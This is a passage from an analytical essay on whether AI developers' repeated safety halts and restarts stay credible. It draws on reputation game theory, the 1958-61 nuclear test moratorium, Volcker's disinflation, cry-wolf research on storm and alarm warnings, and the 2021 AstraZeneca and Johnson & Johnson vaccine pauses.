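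Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a little doubt greatly changes the outcome. Suppose the rivals believe there is a 10 per cent chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting. With these payoffs, the first seventeen rivals stay out, because even a weak store would fight, or probably fight, to protect its reputation. The eighteenth rival enters. A weak store fights it one time in three, and a fight raises the probability that the store is strong from 10 to 25 per cent. A second fight raises it to 50 per cent. If the store gives way, the probability falls to zero and stays there. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) explored the same idea in richer models, responding to economists who thought price wars cost the aggressor too much to make sense.

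A developer that is indifferent to safety may resemble the weak store. While it expects many more incidents, it has a reason to halt properly each time, since regulators and staff will remember. That reason weakens as it expects fewer, for example if it thinks one last race will decide which developer dominates. Its clean record would then be a poor guide to whether it will halt again, because careful and indifferent developers would both have built one.

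The store's sudden loss of reputation in Kreps and Wilson's model applies less well to halts. In the model, a strong store never gives way to a rival, so one retreat proves that a store is weak. Careful developers often restart quickly because the fault was small or absent, so a quick restart doesn't prove that a developer is careless. Kreps and Wilson also had to assume what rivals would conclude from some unexpected retreats. They call their choice "somewhat arbitrary", although their result does require the store's reputation to fall a long way.

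A reputation for halting regardless of the danger would be of little use. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) studies reputations for acting only in the right circumstances, and quotes Thomas Schelling's remark that a threat to shoot someone deters them only if stopping will prevent the shot. Developers similarly need a reputation for halting when there is danger and restarting when it has passed. A count of halts and restarts cannot establish that reputation, because it leaves out the circumstances.

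### Building trust and spending it

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) applies similar reasoning to information. A listener relies on reports from a sender, who may be a friend who shares the listener's interests or an enemy with opposite ones. The friend tells the truth. The listener acts on each report, learns whether it was true, and then faces the same sender again.

Suppose there are two rounds, and the listener initially thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the sender is a friend. In each round a repair has either worked or failed, with even odds, and only the sender knows which. The listener chooses a level of confidence in the repair, where 1 is right if it worked and 0 if it failed. The listener loses the stakes multiplied by the square of the error, and an enemy sender gains whatever the listener loses.

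In the last round, an enemy the listener trusts will lie because it has no future reputation to protect. If it reports that a failed repair worked, a listener who still thinks the sender is probably a friend chooses 0.7, and the enemy gains 0.49 times the stakes. A listener who knows the sender is an enemy ignores the report and chooses 0.5, so the enemy gains only 0.25 times the stakes.

Now suppose the stakes are 1 in the first round and 5 in the last. If the enemy lies in the first round to a listener who fully believes it, it gains 1 but is exposed, so it gains only 1.25 in the last round, for a total of 2.25. If it tells the truth first, it gains nothing in the first round and 2.45 in the last. The enemy therefore tells the truth first and saves its lie for the last round, when the stakes are higher. The listener is right to believe the first report but learns nothing about the sender,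 because a friend would have given the same report.

If both rounds have stakes of 1, an enemy would earn 1.25 in total by lying immediately to a fully trusting listener, but only 0.49 by waiting. The listener therefore cannot fully trust even the first report, and in equilibrium an enemy lies in that report about three times in four. An honest first report now raises the probability that the sender is a friend from 70 to 90 per cent.

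According to Salonen and Wiberg's (1987) summary of Sobel's idea in *Reputation Pays*, an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend, and partnerships last "until someone cashes in". A developer that keeps to its restart conditions on a minor product has therefore given little evidence about what it will do with its most valuable model.

A careless developer simply wants to restart, whereas an enemy in Sobel's sense wants observers to be wrong. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies this kind of bias in an adviser who wants the same decision whatever the facts. Suppose a careless developer always reports that it is safe to restart, while a careful one says so only when its tests agree, and the tests are right 80 per cent of the time. If the system turns out to be safe, 80 per cent of careful developers and all careless ones will have called it safe, so the report multiplies the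 odds that the developer is careless by 1.25. If the system turns out to be dangerous, only 20 per cent of careful developers will have called it safe, and the odds rise fivefold. Even a restart that proves harmless therefore reduces trust in the developer slightly, though a harmful one reduces it far more.

Morris shows that an honest adviser who expects to be consulted again may lie to protect their reputation, much as the honest mechanic would do an unnecessary tune-up. But in this model, concern for reputation also makes biased advisers distort less and can help the listener learn whom to trust. Whether the listener gains overall depends on the values of the model's parameters.

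### Three quick restarts and one recurrence

Suppose an observer starts with a 30 per cent probability that a developer stages its halts, and that a developer that stages halts is 1.8 times as likely to restart quickly as one that does not. This ratio is close to the one in the earlier example of a restart within 14 days. The starting odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43, and each quick restart multiplies them by 1.8. After one, two and three quick restarts, the odds are 0.77, 1.39 and 2.50, which correspond to probabilities of about 44, 58 and 71 per cent.

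Suppose that developers who stage their halts are three times as likely as others to have a fault return after they said they had fixed it. One such recurrence raises the probability that a developer stages its halts from 30 to 56 per cent, almost as much as two quick restarts would. If the recurrence follows a quick restart, the probability rises from 44 to 70 per cent, about the same as after three quick restarts.

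The ratio for a recurrence should be smaller if the fault is hard to repair, because honest teams would often fail to fix it too. It should also be smaller for a mistake that a careful company might make, such as the configuration error behind OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026.

A recurrence may also reveal weak engineering in a company that halted in good faith. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which applies reputation theory to delegating work to AI, gives the sender two hidden traits, honesty and ability. Observers of halts also need to judge both the company's honesty and its ability.

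### When three restarts are one piece of evidence

The rise to 71 per cent assumes that the restarts are independent, meaning that once the observer knows whether a developer stages its halts, the speed of one restart gives no further clue to the speed of the next. In practice, one restart's speed usually does help predict the next, because a company with a fast repair team, or with alarm rules that produce many brief halts, will restart quickly every time for the same reason.

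Suppose developers that stage their halts restart quickly 90 per cent of the time. Half of honest developers have fast teams and also restart quickly 90 per cent of the time, while the other half have slow teams and do so 10 per cent of the time. Honest developers as a group then restart quickly half the time, so a developer that stages its halts is 1.8 times as likely as an honest one to restart quickly after its first halt. But that first quick restart also makes it unlikely that the developer is honest and slow. A second one adds very little evidence of staging, because honest developers with fast teams restart quickly just as often as developers that stage their halts.

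| Probability that the developer stages its halts | At the start | After one quick restart | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts are independent | 30% | 44% | 58% | 71% |
| Half of honest developers have fast teams | 30% | 44% | 46% | 46% |

The same outside pressure can cause several restarts, for example if a company restarts three times in the months before a stock-market listing. A single neglected network can also cause every recurrence of a problem. Counting each cycle as separate evidence against a company therefore tends to overstate the case.

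### How reputations fade and recover

Reputations can also change when observers have only imperfect signals of a developer's conduct. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a player in this position cannot indefinitely keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be credible if everyone knew its type. A trusted player can lapse without losing its reputation, because observers may blame bad luck. But repeated lapses form a pattern, from which observers eventually learn what the player is like. A developer that halts only to protect its reputation would therefore eventually lose it, though the theorem does not establish how soon.

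Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends Sobel's model to financial insiders whose private information is sometimes wrong. Because honest insiders also make mistakes, a false announcement does not prove dishonesty, and opportunists can mislead the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Similarly, if honest attempts at repair often fail, observers will be slow to identify a developer that never attempted one.

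Under the theorem of Cripps and colleagues, a developer that observers have correctly judged careless has no way to regain their trust. To regain it, the developer must change, or observers must at least think it might have changed. Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, models such change by letting a government's type vary at random over time. In this model, untrustworthy governments betray the public erratically, and people regain trust only gradually after a betrayal.

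Suppose a flagrant breach convinces everyone that a developer is careless. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a careless developer becomes careful, perhaps through new leadership, and a 5 per cent chance of the reverse. With no further evidence, the probability that the developer is careful reaches 10 per cent after one year, 26 per cent after three and 37 per cent after five, and it never passes 67 per cent. Suppose instead that the developer halts once a year and keeps its restart condition each time. If careful developers always keep their conditions and careless ones do so half the time, the probability reaches 62 per cent after three years. Further halts can therefore rebuild trust lost in earlier ones, if observers can tell whether the developer kept its conditions.

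### Whether observers consult the record at all

All these models assume that observers learn from past conduct. Political scientists have disagreed for decades over whether governments judge each other this way.

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer examined crises in the decade before the First World War and argued that people attribute others' behaviour to character when they dislike it and to circumstances when they like it. A government that wants its ally to stand firm may therefore decide that the ally is weak if it retreats, but will seldom conclude that it is resolute if it stands firm. If people judge companies similarly, those who want AI development to stop will attribute a restart to the company's character and a halt to a convenient gap in its schedule. Developers could then earn a reputation for restarting but would rarely earn one for stopping.

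In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that leaders in the crises of the 1930s and the Cold War judged an opponent's threats by its present power and interests, and paid little attention to its earlier retreats. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American leaders took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear strength grew. On this view, observers would judge a new halt by how dangerous the model is and what the company stands to lose, and would care little about how the previous halt ended.

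Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), object that past actions influence what observers believe about a country's interests, so the two explanations are not really rivals. An official who concluded from an earlier retreat that a country cares little about an island may later mention only the country's interests. They also argue that focusing on crises biases the search for reputation's effects. If a reputation for firmness scares challengers away, its greatest effect is to prevent crises, and a historian reading the records of actual crises will miss it.

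The two therefore used statistics on military disputes to study which countries get challenged in the first place. They found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges than those that had stood firm. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, which presents their argument to a wider audience, points to similar patterns elsewhere, such as governments facing more separatist challenges after conceding to rebels. Because these comparisons are not experiments, a weakness the data do not capture may explain both why a country backed down and why it was challenged again.

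In a reply that War on the Rocks also published, a sceptic accepted that a country's record probably influences potential adversaries but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much a reputation formed in one situation affects the next, and later research suggests that it matters mostly in disputes linked to the earlier one. LeVeck and Narang (2017) make a similar point about broken alliances in *How International Reputation Matters*. A violation that any ally would have committed in the same position does not help predict future reliability, because it does not distinguish reliable allies from unreliable ones.

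Halts at one AI company usually resemble each other more than a dispute in Berlin resembles one in Cuba, so the company's record should be stronger evidence of how it will handle the next halt. Press's argument still applies when circumstances change. A company that restarted early when its models were fairly harmless might wait much longer with a model that frightened its staff.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

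The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it was suspending its nuclear tests. Many Western officials dismissed the move as propaganda because the Soviet Union had just completed a large series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. The Soviet government had reserved the right to resume if other powers continued testing. They did, and it resumed on 30 September.

This first restart did not prevent a second halt. The United States and Britain stopped testing at the end of October 1958, when treaty talks began in Geneva, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. The halt had no inspection system. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested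 its first bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including one of roughly 50 megatons, the largest ever. Nobody could have prepared such a series in two days, so the Soviet Union had been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating.

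President Kennedy resumed underground nuclear tests in September 1961. On 2 March 1962, he announced that atmospheric tests would follow unless the United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement, and said that Americans now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected halting again while staying ready to test, arguing that top scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never take place.

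The Soviet Union first resumed testing under a condition it had stated in advance, and the United States still joined a moratorium weeks later. After the second Soviet restart, Kennedy refused to repeat the arrangement. This difference fits an account based on likelihood ratios better than one based on counting restarts. A government that sincerely wanted a lasting halt might well have resumed in 1958, when its rivals were still testing, but it would have been much less likely to prepare a huge series in secret during negotiations. Press could reply that Kennedy was responding to present interests. Kennedy cited both the broken negotiations and the advantages gained from a long series of tests, so the case is consistent with both explanations.

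Kennedy's distrust was also narrower than his words suggest. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. This moratorium also had no inspectors, but other countries could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It left out underground tests because these were hard to distinguish from earthquakes and the sides could not agree on inspections. The broken moratorium had led American leaders to accept only halts they could check.

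### Stop-and-go monetary policy

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, went through a longer series of cycles. In the late 1960s and the 1970s it repeatedly raised interest rates to reduce inflation, then cut them when unemployment rose. Consumer prices rose by less than 2 per cent in 1965, about 6 per cent in 1970 and 11 per cent in 1974. Employers and unions had good reason to expect the next round of rate rises to end early too.

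Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and announced a tougher policy that October. The Federal Reserve's main interest rate passed 17 per cent in April 1980. A recession began, and by July the rate had fallen to about 9 per cent, although inflation was still around 13 per cent. The public might have thought that the Federal Reserve had become a different type of institution under a new chairman, but letting rates fall while inflation was so high looked like its old behaviour. The rate was back at about 19 per cent by January 1981, and this time the Federal Reserve kept its policy tight for much longer.

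Investors were slow to believe that the Federal Reserve would bring inflation down. The yield on ten-year government bonds, which rises when investors expect more inflation, climbed from about 13 per cent at the end of 1980 to more than 15 per cent in September 1981, even though inflation was falling. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in late 1982. Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King argue in *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation* (2005) that reducing inflation lowered output and employment mainly because people did not fully believe in the policy. They found from transcripts of the Federal Reserve's policy committee that its members treated long-term interest rates as a measure of their own credibility.

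Lowering inflation can lead to more job losses when workers doubt that the central bank will see it through. Suppose workers see a 70 per cent chance that the bank will give up, leaving inflation at 10 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that it will bring inflation down to 4 per cent. They ask for pay rises that match expected inflation of 8.2 per cent. If the bank persists, wages rise 4.2 percentage points faster than prices, and employers cut jobs. The job losses then put pressure on the bank to give up, as workers thought it probably would. Even a sincere bank may be tempted to ease policy once wages are settled, a problem that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed in 1977.

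A developer with a record of early restarts could face a similar trap. Rivals that expect a short halt will not slow down, so the developer falls further behind while halted and has more reason to restart early.

The Federal Reserve's record supports the view that repeated reversals reduce belief in the next attempt. Bond yields are an imperfect measure of that belief, since they also reflect government borrowing and the central bank's short-term rates. Credibility recovered gradually, as in Phelan's model. In mid-1984, with inflation near 4 per cent, the ten-year yield was still above 13 per cent, and it did not fall to about 7 per cent until 1986. Investors could check the results in official price figures every month.

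## Measured responses to repeated false alarms

The evidence from investors' doubts about the Federal Reserve covers only one institution, in a period when much else changed. Storm warnings and alarms offer many more cases, and researchers can measure both how often the warnings were false and how people responded to the next one. Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for cases where people respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false. The frequency of false warnings is usually measured by the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings after which the event does not happen.

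### Laboratory experiments

In experiments reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time. The threat came as three successive warnings, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, so people who doubted the alarm at the start seldom changed their minds as it grew more urgent.

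Breznitz controlled both the warnings and the shock, so his volunteers had good reason to expect another cancellation. A weather forecaster controls only the warning, not the tornado. A developer has partial control because it cannot decide whether a fault is real but does decide when the halt ends. A quick restart is therefore somewhat like a cancelled shock.

People also adjust to alarms that are sometimes right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 per cent of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, while the rest used an all-or-nothing strategy. The response rate fell almost one for one with reliability, which is a large effect, but this was a laboratory task in which a missed alarm harmed nobody.

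Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually a mistake. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true, each response loses 1 point, and ignoring a true alarm loses 5. Over 100 alarms, someone who always responds loses 100 points and someone who never responds loses 125. Someone who responds to a random quarter loses 25 points by responding and ignores about 19 true alarms, for a total loss of about 119.

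LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether reducing false alarms or stating the odds helps more. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiment in detail. The analysis covered 354 students, who each managed a road-maintenance company for 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of game money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20 per cent.

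Most students received advice from a computer, which recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. Some also saw the chance of frost. Students rated their trust in the forecast from 1 to 6. The compliance score compares advised students' choices with those of students who received no advice, so a score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

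| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | False alarms | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Trust rose slightly as false alarms became rarer, but compliance did not rise as much. With the threshold at 40 per cent, the computer gave 8 false alarms instead of 38, but it failed to recommend salting on 11 of the 18 nights when the roads froze. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

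Stating the probability had a larger effect. At the 20 per cent threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average avoidable loss from about $130 a night to about $71. The gain in trust could be due to chance. The students were playing for a few dollars. In every group that received advice, more than half of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when false alarms are rare. In an earlier version of the game, where nearly 60 per cent of the salting recommendations were false alarms, students followed the advice for an average of only three nights before abandoning it.

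Designers of warning systems must trade off false alarms against missed dangers. Ugarov et al. (2026) point out in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* that designers have had little guidance on where to set the warning threshold, beyond an assumption that users mind both errors equally.

### Field studies that find an effect

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. But they did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

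In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report telephone interviews with 804 people, conducted between 2008 and 2010 within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, about what they had done in response. Their estimate implies that the odds of taking any protective action fell by about 18 per cent for each ten-point rise in a county's false-alarm ratio. They describe this as the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link but urge caution. Only 11 per cent of sampled households took part, and the survey overrepresented women, white people and people over 65.

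*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to the question of credibility because it measured trust. In a large regional survey, people who thought the tornado warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared the answers with official archives and found that opinions about accuracy depended partly on real experience. Both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust. A weakness of the survey is that people may behave differently when a siren sounds.

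### Field studies that find little or no effect

Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the Carolina coast within two months of each other in 1996. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Susan Cutter examined how residents responded to repeated evacuation orders. Trainor and colleagues count the study among those that found no cry-wolf effect. According to LeClerc, it suggested that false alarms bothered residents less than official orders that took no account of their own situation. Two storms are a short series, however. LeClerc also cites field research by Burnside in which past false alarms were a factor in decisions to stay.

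Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to examine 497 automatic alerts at five air traffic control centres. These alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close, and 47 per cent of them were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

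Student pilots in a laboratory responded differently. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), they complied less as the alerts became more prone to false alarms, and got better at the flying task they were doing at the same time. Ignoring a poor alarm may therefore have been a sensible use of their attention. The results may differ because controllers are trained professionals who watch the traffic themselves, or because the field study covered only five centres and missed a small effect.

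Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran the largest of these studies of the public, *Cry Wolf Effect?*. In 2016 they ran four online surveys with 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and matched the answers to county records. Neither the false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action after a past warning. After a false alarm, 58 per cent of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44 per cent said they would be more critical and 38 per cent said they would second-guess the next one. Respondents also reported more relief and gratitude, with no increase in anger.

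Chance alone probably does not explain why Lim and colleagues disagree with Trainor and colleagues. Given the usual margin of error, the telephone survey implies that a ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio lowers the odds of acting by between 7 and 28 per cent. On the same scale, the online surveys are consistent with a fall of at most about 3 per cent in one pair and 6 per cent in the other. But Lim and colleagues held constant how accurate people thought the alerts were. If false alarms discourage people from acting by making alerts seem inaccurate, this adjustment would hide part of the effect. Their participants were also recalling older events, so they had more time to forget or embellish what they did.

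The studies also lead to conflicting practical advice. Lim and colleagues tell forecasters who are unsure to issue the warning. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms raised casualties by about as much as earlier warnings reduced them, so the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes.

### Why the studies disagree

Most people do not know how often their warnings are false. Participants in the online surveys estimated 39 per cent on average, but the true figure for their counties was about 87 per cent, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual rates. In the telephone survey, 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, though more than half of warnings were false in most of their areas. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody tells the public when a warning turns out to be false, or why.

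In the telephone survey, the actual false alarm ratio predicted behaviour but the ratio people perceived did not. This is hard to square with the simplest account of the cry-wolf effect, in which people keep a rough count of false alarms and lose faith in warnings. People may learn from false alarms without being able to report them, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way, such as weaker storms. Lim and colleagues even found that a perceived ratio ten points higher went with 8 per cent higher odds of acting. Perhaps people who take warnings seriously also notice more of the false ones. But Lim and colleagues also cite Jauernic and van den Broeke's survey of Nebraska undergraduates, which found the opposite.

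People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define one, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, like a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 per cent described a warning without good cause, and a few of them said the forecasters had lied. The survey does not establish that baseless warnings do more damage than near misses, though one would expect them to. Neither definition predicted whether people took shelter, and the link between the definitions and the perceived number of false alarms changed direction when the researchers allowed for other factors.

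The evidence that explanations help is somewhat better. Victoria University of Wellington's overview *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally do not make people less likely to respond appropriately, provided they understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) finds that warnings prompt less action over time for hazards with a high false-alarm ratio, but it also states that openness can reduce scepticism. LeClerc cites research on car warning systems in which drivers tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause. The road-salting experiment is the cleanest test, and it found that explanations had a modest benefit.

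Some warnings are also more burdensome to respond to than others. In the telephone survey, a ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio was associated with about 24 per cent lower odds of seeking information or protecting property, and about 39 per cent lower odds of sheltering, each compared with doing nothing. This fits the idea that people give up the more burdensome response first. Hurricane evacuation does not fit this idea. Leaving home for days is far more burdensome than going down to a basement, yet Dow and Cutter found that false alarms had little effect on evacuation.

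Access to other information explains more of the pattern. Controllers have their own radar screens, and coastal residents can follow a hurricane on the news for days. A student pilot who is busy flying, or a family with ten minutes before a tornado, depends much more on the alarm itself. If this is right, the cry-wolf effect should be strongest among people who have no other source of information. Most outsiders are in that position during a halt at an AI company, while the company's own engineers are more like the controllers.

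### From warnings to halts

Figures for sheltering and evacuation may exaggerate how much belief in safety halts would fall after false alarms. Some people who stay at home after a false hurricane alarm believe the new warning but cannot afford another week in a motel. In a safety halt the developer pays, and most of the audience decides only whether to believe. Measures of trust are therefore a better guide. In the road-salting experiment, average trust rose by less than half a point on the six-point scale when the false-alarm ratio fell from 68 to 53 per cent.

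There is also reason to expect repeated false alarms to reduce belief in halts more than they reduce sheltering from tornadoes. Someone who thinks a tornado warning has a one-in-four chance of being right may still go to the basement, because staying upstairs could be fatal. An observer who doubts a halt can dismiss it without immediate consequences. No study has measured which of these differences matters more.

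It is reasonable to doubt a halt in proportion to the developer's record. If a quarter of a developer's past halts uncovered a real hazard, and nothing distinguishes the next one, an observer should give it a 25 per cent chance of doing so. The participants in Bliss's experiment went wrong by matching their actions, not just their beliefs, to the alarm's reliability. A regulator would be wrong to treat a 25 per cent chance as nothing and decline to investigate a hazard that could kill people.

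Some audiences do lose something by responding to a halt, and the studies of sheltering and evacuation are more relevant to them. A rival that slows down in response falls behind its competitors, and a regulator that opens an inquiry uses up scarce staff time. Patients who miss a dose during a vaccine suspension bear part of the burden, and an employee who reports a hazard may risk their career.

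A developer gives up work by halting, while a forecaster gives up little by issuing a tornado warning. Unlike a false tornado warning, a halt is therefore some evidence that the concern was taken seriously, even when no problem is found. This should help people keep believing that the next concern is real. It does much less to convince them that the halt will last. The weather studies can't show how false alarms affect that second belief, because a tornado warning expires at a time stated in advance and nobody has to trust the forecaster to keep it in force.

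Residents can usually see that no tornado came, but outsiders may never learn whether a developer found a real hazard during a halt. If people forget most false alarms that nobody announces, a developer that says little about its halts could keep its credibility through many false alarms, but it would get no credit for finding real hazards. LeClerc and Joslyn's result instead favours stating the developer's estimate of the danger at the start of each halt, which would also let outsiders check its record.

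## Halts and restarts in biology and medicine

When regulators halt a medicine, they usually publish what they found and why they later allowed its use again. Patients then choose whether to take it, and researchers can count how many do. Outsiders can therefore follow these halts from start to finish, which they could rarely do with the AI halts of 2026.

Willingness to take a medicine is an imperfect measure of belief in a halt. People may refuse a vaccine during a suspension because they fully believe the concern is real. Refusal after the restart is more informative, since it suggests that they doubt the problem was resolved.

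### The AstraZeneca suspensions of March 2021

Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 11 March 2021, after reports of rare blood clots. Most other EU countries followed within days. They were waiting for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, so in effect an outside body decided when the restart condition was met. On 18 March the EMA said the benefits outweighed the risk, and 15 governments reinstated the vaccine within hours, but Denmark and Norway never did.

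People across Europe could read about the clots, but only some countries suspended the vaccine. Researchers have used this difference to separate the effect of the suspension from the effect of the clots themselves.

Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not, from January to early May. They left out Denmark and Norway, so their estimate is for a halt followed by a restart. In countries that paused, the share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine fell by 0.52 percentage points relative to the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share for AstraZeneca's vaccine alone rose by 0.56 points, which could also be chance. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way for all vaccines, so the study rules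 out a collapse in vaccination but not a moderate fall. Twelve of the 28 countries also restricted AstraZeneca's vaccine to older people from April, but dropping them did not change the result.

Surveys found a clearer effect on what people said they would do. Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, asked people in eight countries whether they would take an approved vaccine if the health authorities advised it. That question is close to asking whether they would believe a restart. After 10 March, agreement fell by 11 points in the five countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine and by 1 point, possibly by chance, in the three that did not. In Germany, France, Italy and Sweden, it fell when other countries suspended the vaccine, then by another 7 points after their own governments did. However,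 the baseline comes from a single day, with perhaps 360 respondents across the five suspending countries. Agreement had partly recovered by April.

*Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) used survey data from 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries, recruited largely through Facebook. The share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 5 to 7 percentage points more in the 17 countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 than in the rest. The "after" period ran from 16 to 28 March, and most governments had resumed using the vaccine by the 19th, so much of the extra hesitancy was recorded after the European Medicines Agency had reassured the public.

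The timing of events in Italy also suggests that the halt itself reduced AstraZeneca vaccinations. VoxEU's *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* summarises a study by Deiana and colleagues, who compared daily AstraZeneca doses with daily Pfizer doses. News reports of clots before the suspension had no significant effect on AstraZeneca doses. After the four-day halt, doses were 55 per cent below the level the researchers would have expected, and two weeks later still 58 per cent below it. The gap was wider in regions where more people had searched online for "thrombosis" and narrower in regions with more COVID-19 cases.

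The Italian figure probably overstates the loss. If someone refuses AstraZeneca and takes Pfizer instead, one count falls and the other rises, so each switch widens the gap by two doses. Switching would also explain how AstraZeneca's vaccine could lose share in Italy while total vaccination across Europe hardly changed. It does not explain why Jain and Lorgelly found no difference for AstraZeneca's vaccine itself between countries that paused and countries that never did. Doubts may have spread to the countries that never paused, which would make the two groups look alike.

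A Dutch study found the same difference between attitudes to the product and attitudes to the wider programme. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public’s vaccination intentions*, surveyed people shortly before the Dutch suspension and again once vaccinations had resumed. Intentions to get vaccinated had not changed, but trust in the government's campaign had fallen by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Respondents were much less willing to take AstraZeneca's vaccine than COVID-19 vaccines in general.

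The damage was also concentrated among people with less trust in science. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, tracked survey answers week by week and found that hesitancy rose by 4 points just after the suspensions, then mostly subsided. People with high trust in science hardly reacted. Hesitancy among the rest rose by more than 8 points relative to that group, mainly because they feared the vaccine. The study appears to use the same survey as Agosti and colleagues, so the two results are not independent.

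Only one study isolates the effect of the restart. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey just before the EMA's press conference with those who answered just after it. Willingness to be vaccinated rose by almost 50 points, from about 33 to 82 per cent. The estimate is based on fewer than 150 people, and the true increase could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 points. Since 83 per cent were willing over the whole survey period, the 33 per cent figure may partly reflect who happened to answer that week. An increase is believable, but the study does not show whether the EMA's verdict or the governments' decisions to restart did more to reassure people.

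### The Johnson & Johnson pause

US health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April 2021, after six reports of a rare type of clot. Anthony Fauci, the White House's chief medical adviser on COVID-19, expected the pause to last "days to weeks", and Janet Woodcock, acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), expected "a matter of days" (Advisory Board, 2021). The pause ended on 23 April.

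The agencies set their own restart condition, a review of the clot cases, but an outside advisory committee examined the evidence in public before they ended the pause. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* explains that the committee weighed the clots expected over the next six months against the hospital admissions and deaths that the vaccine would prevent. The agencies accepted that the vaccine caused the clots, but they added a warning and resumed its use because the benefits were larger.

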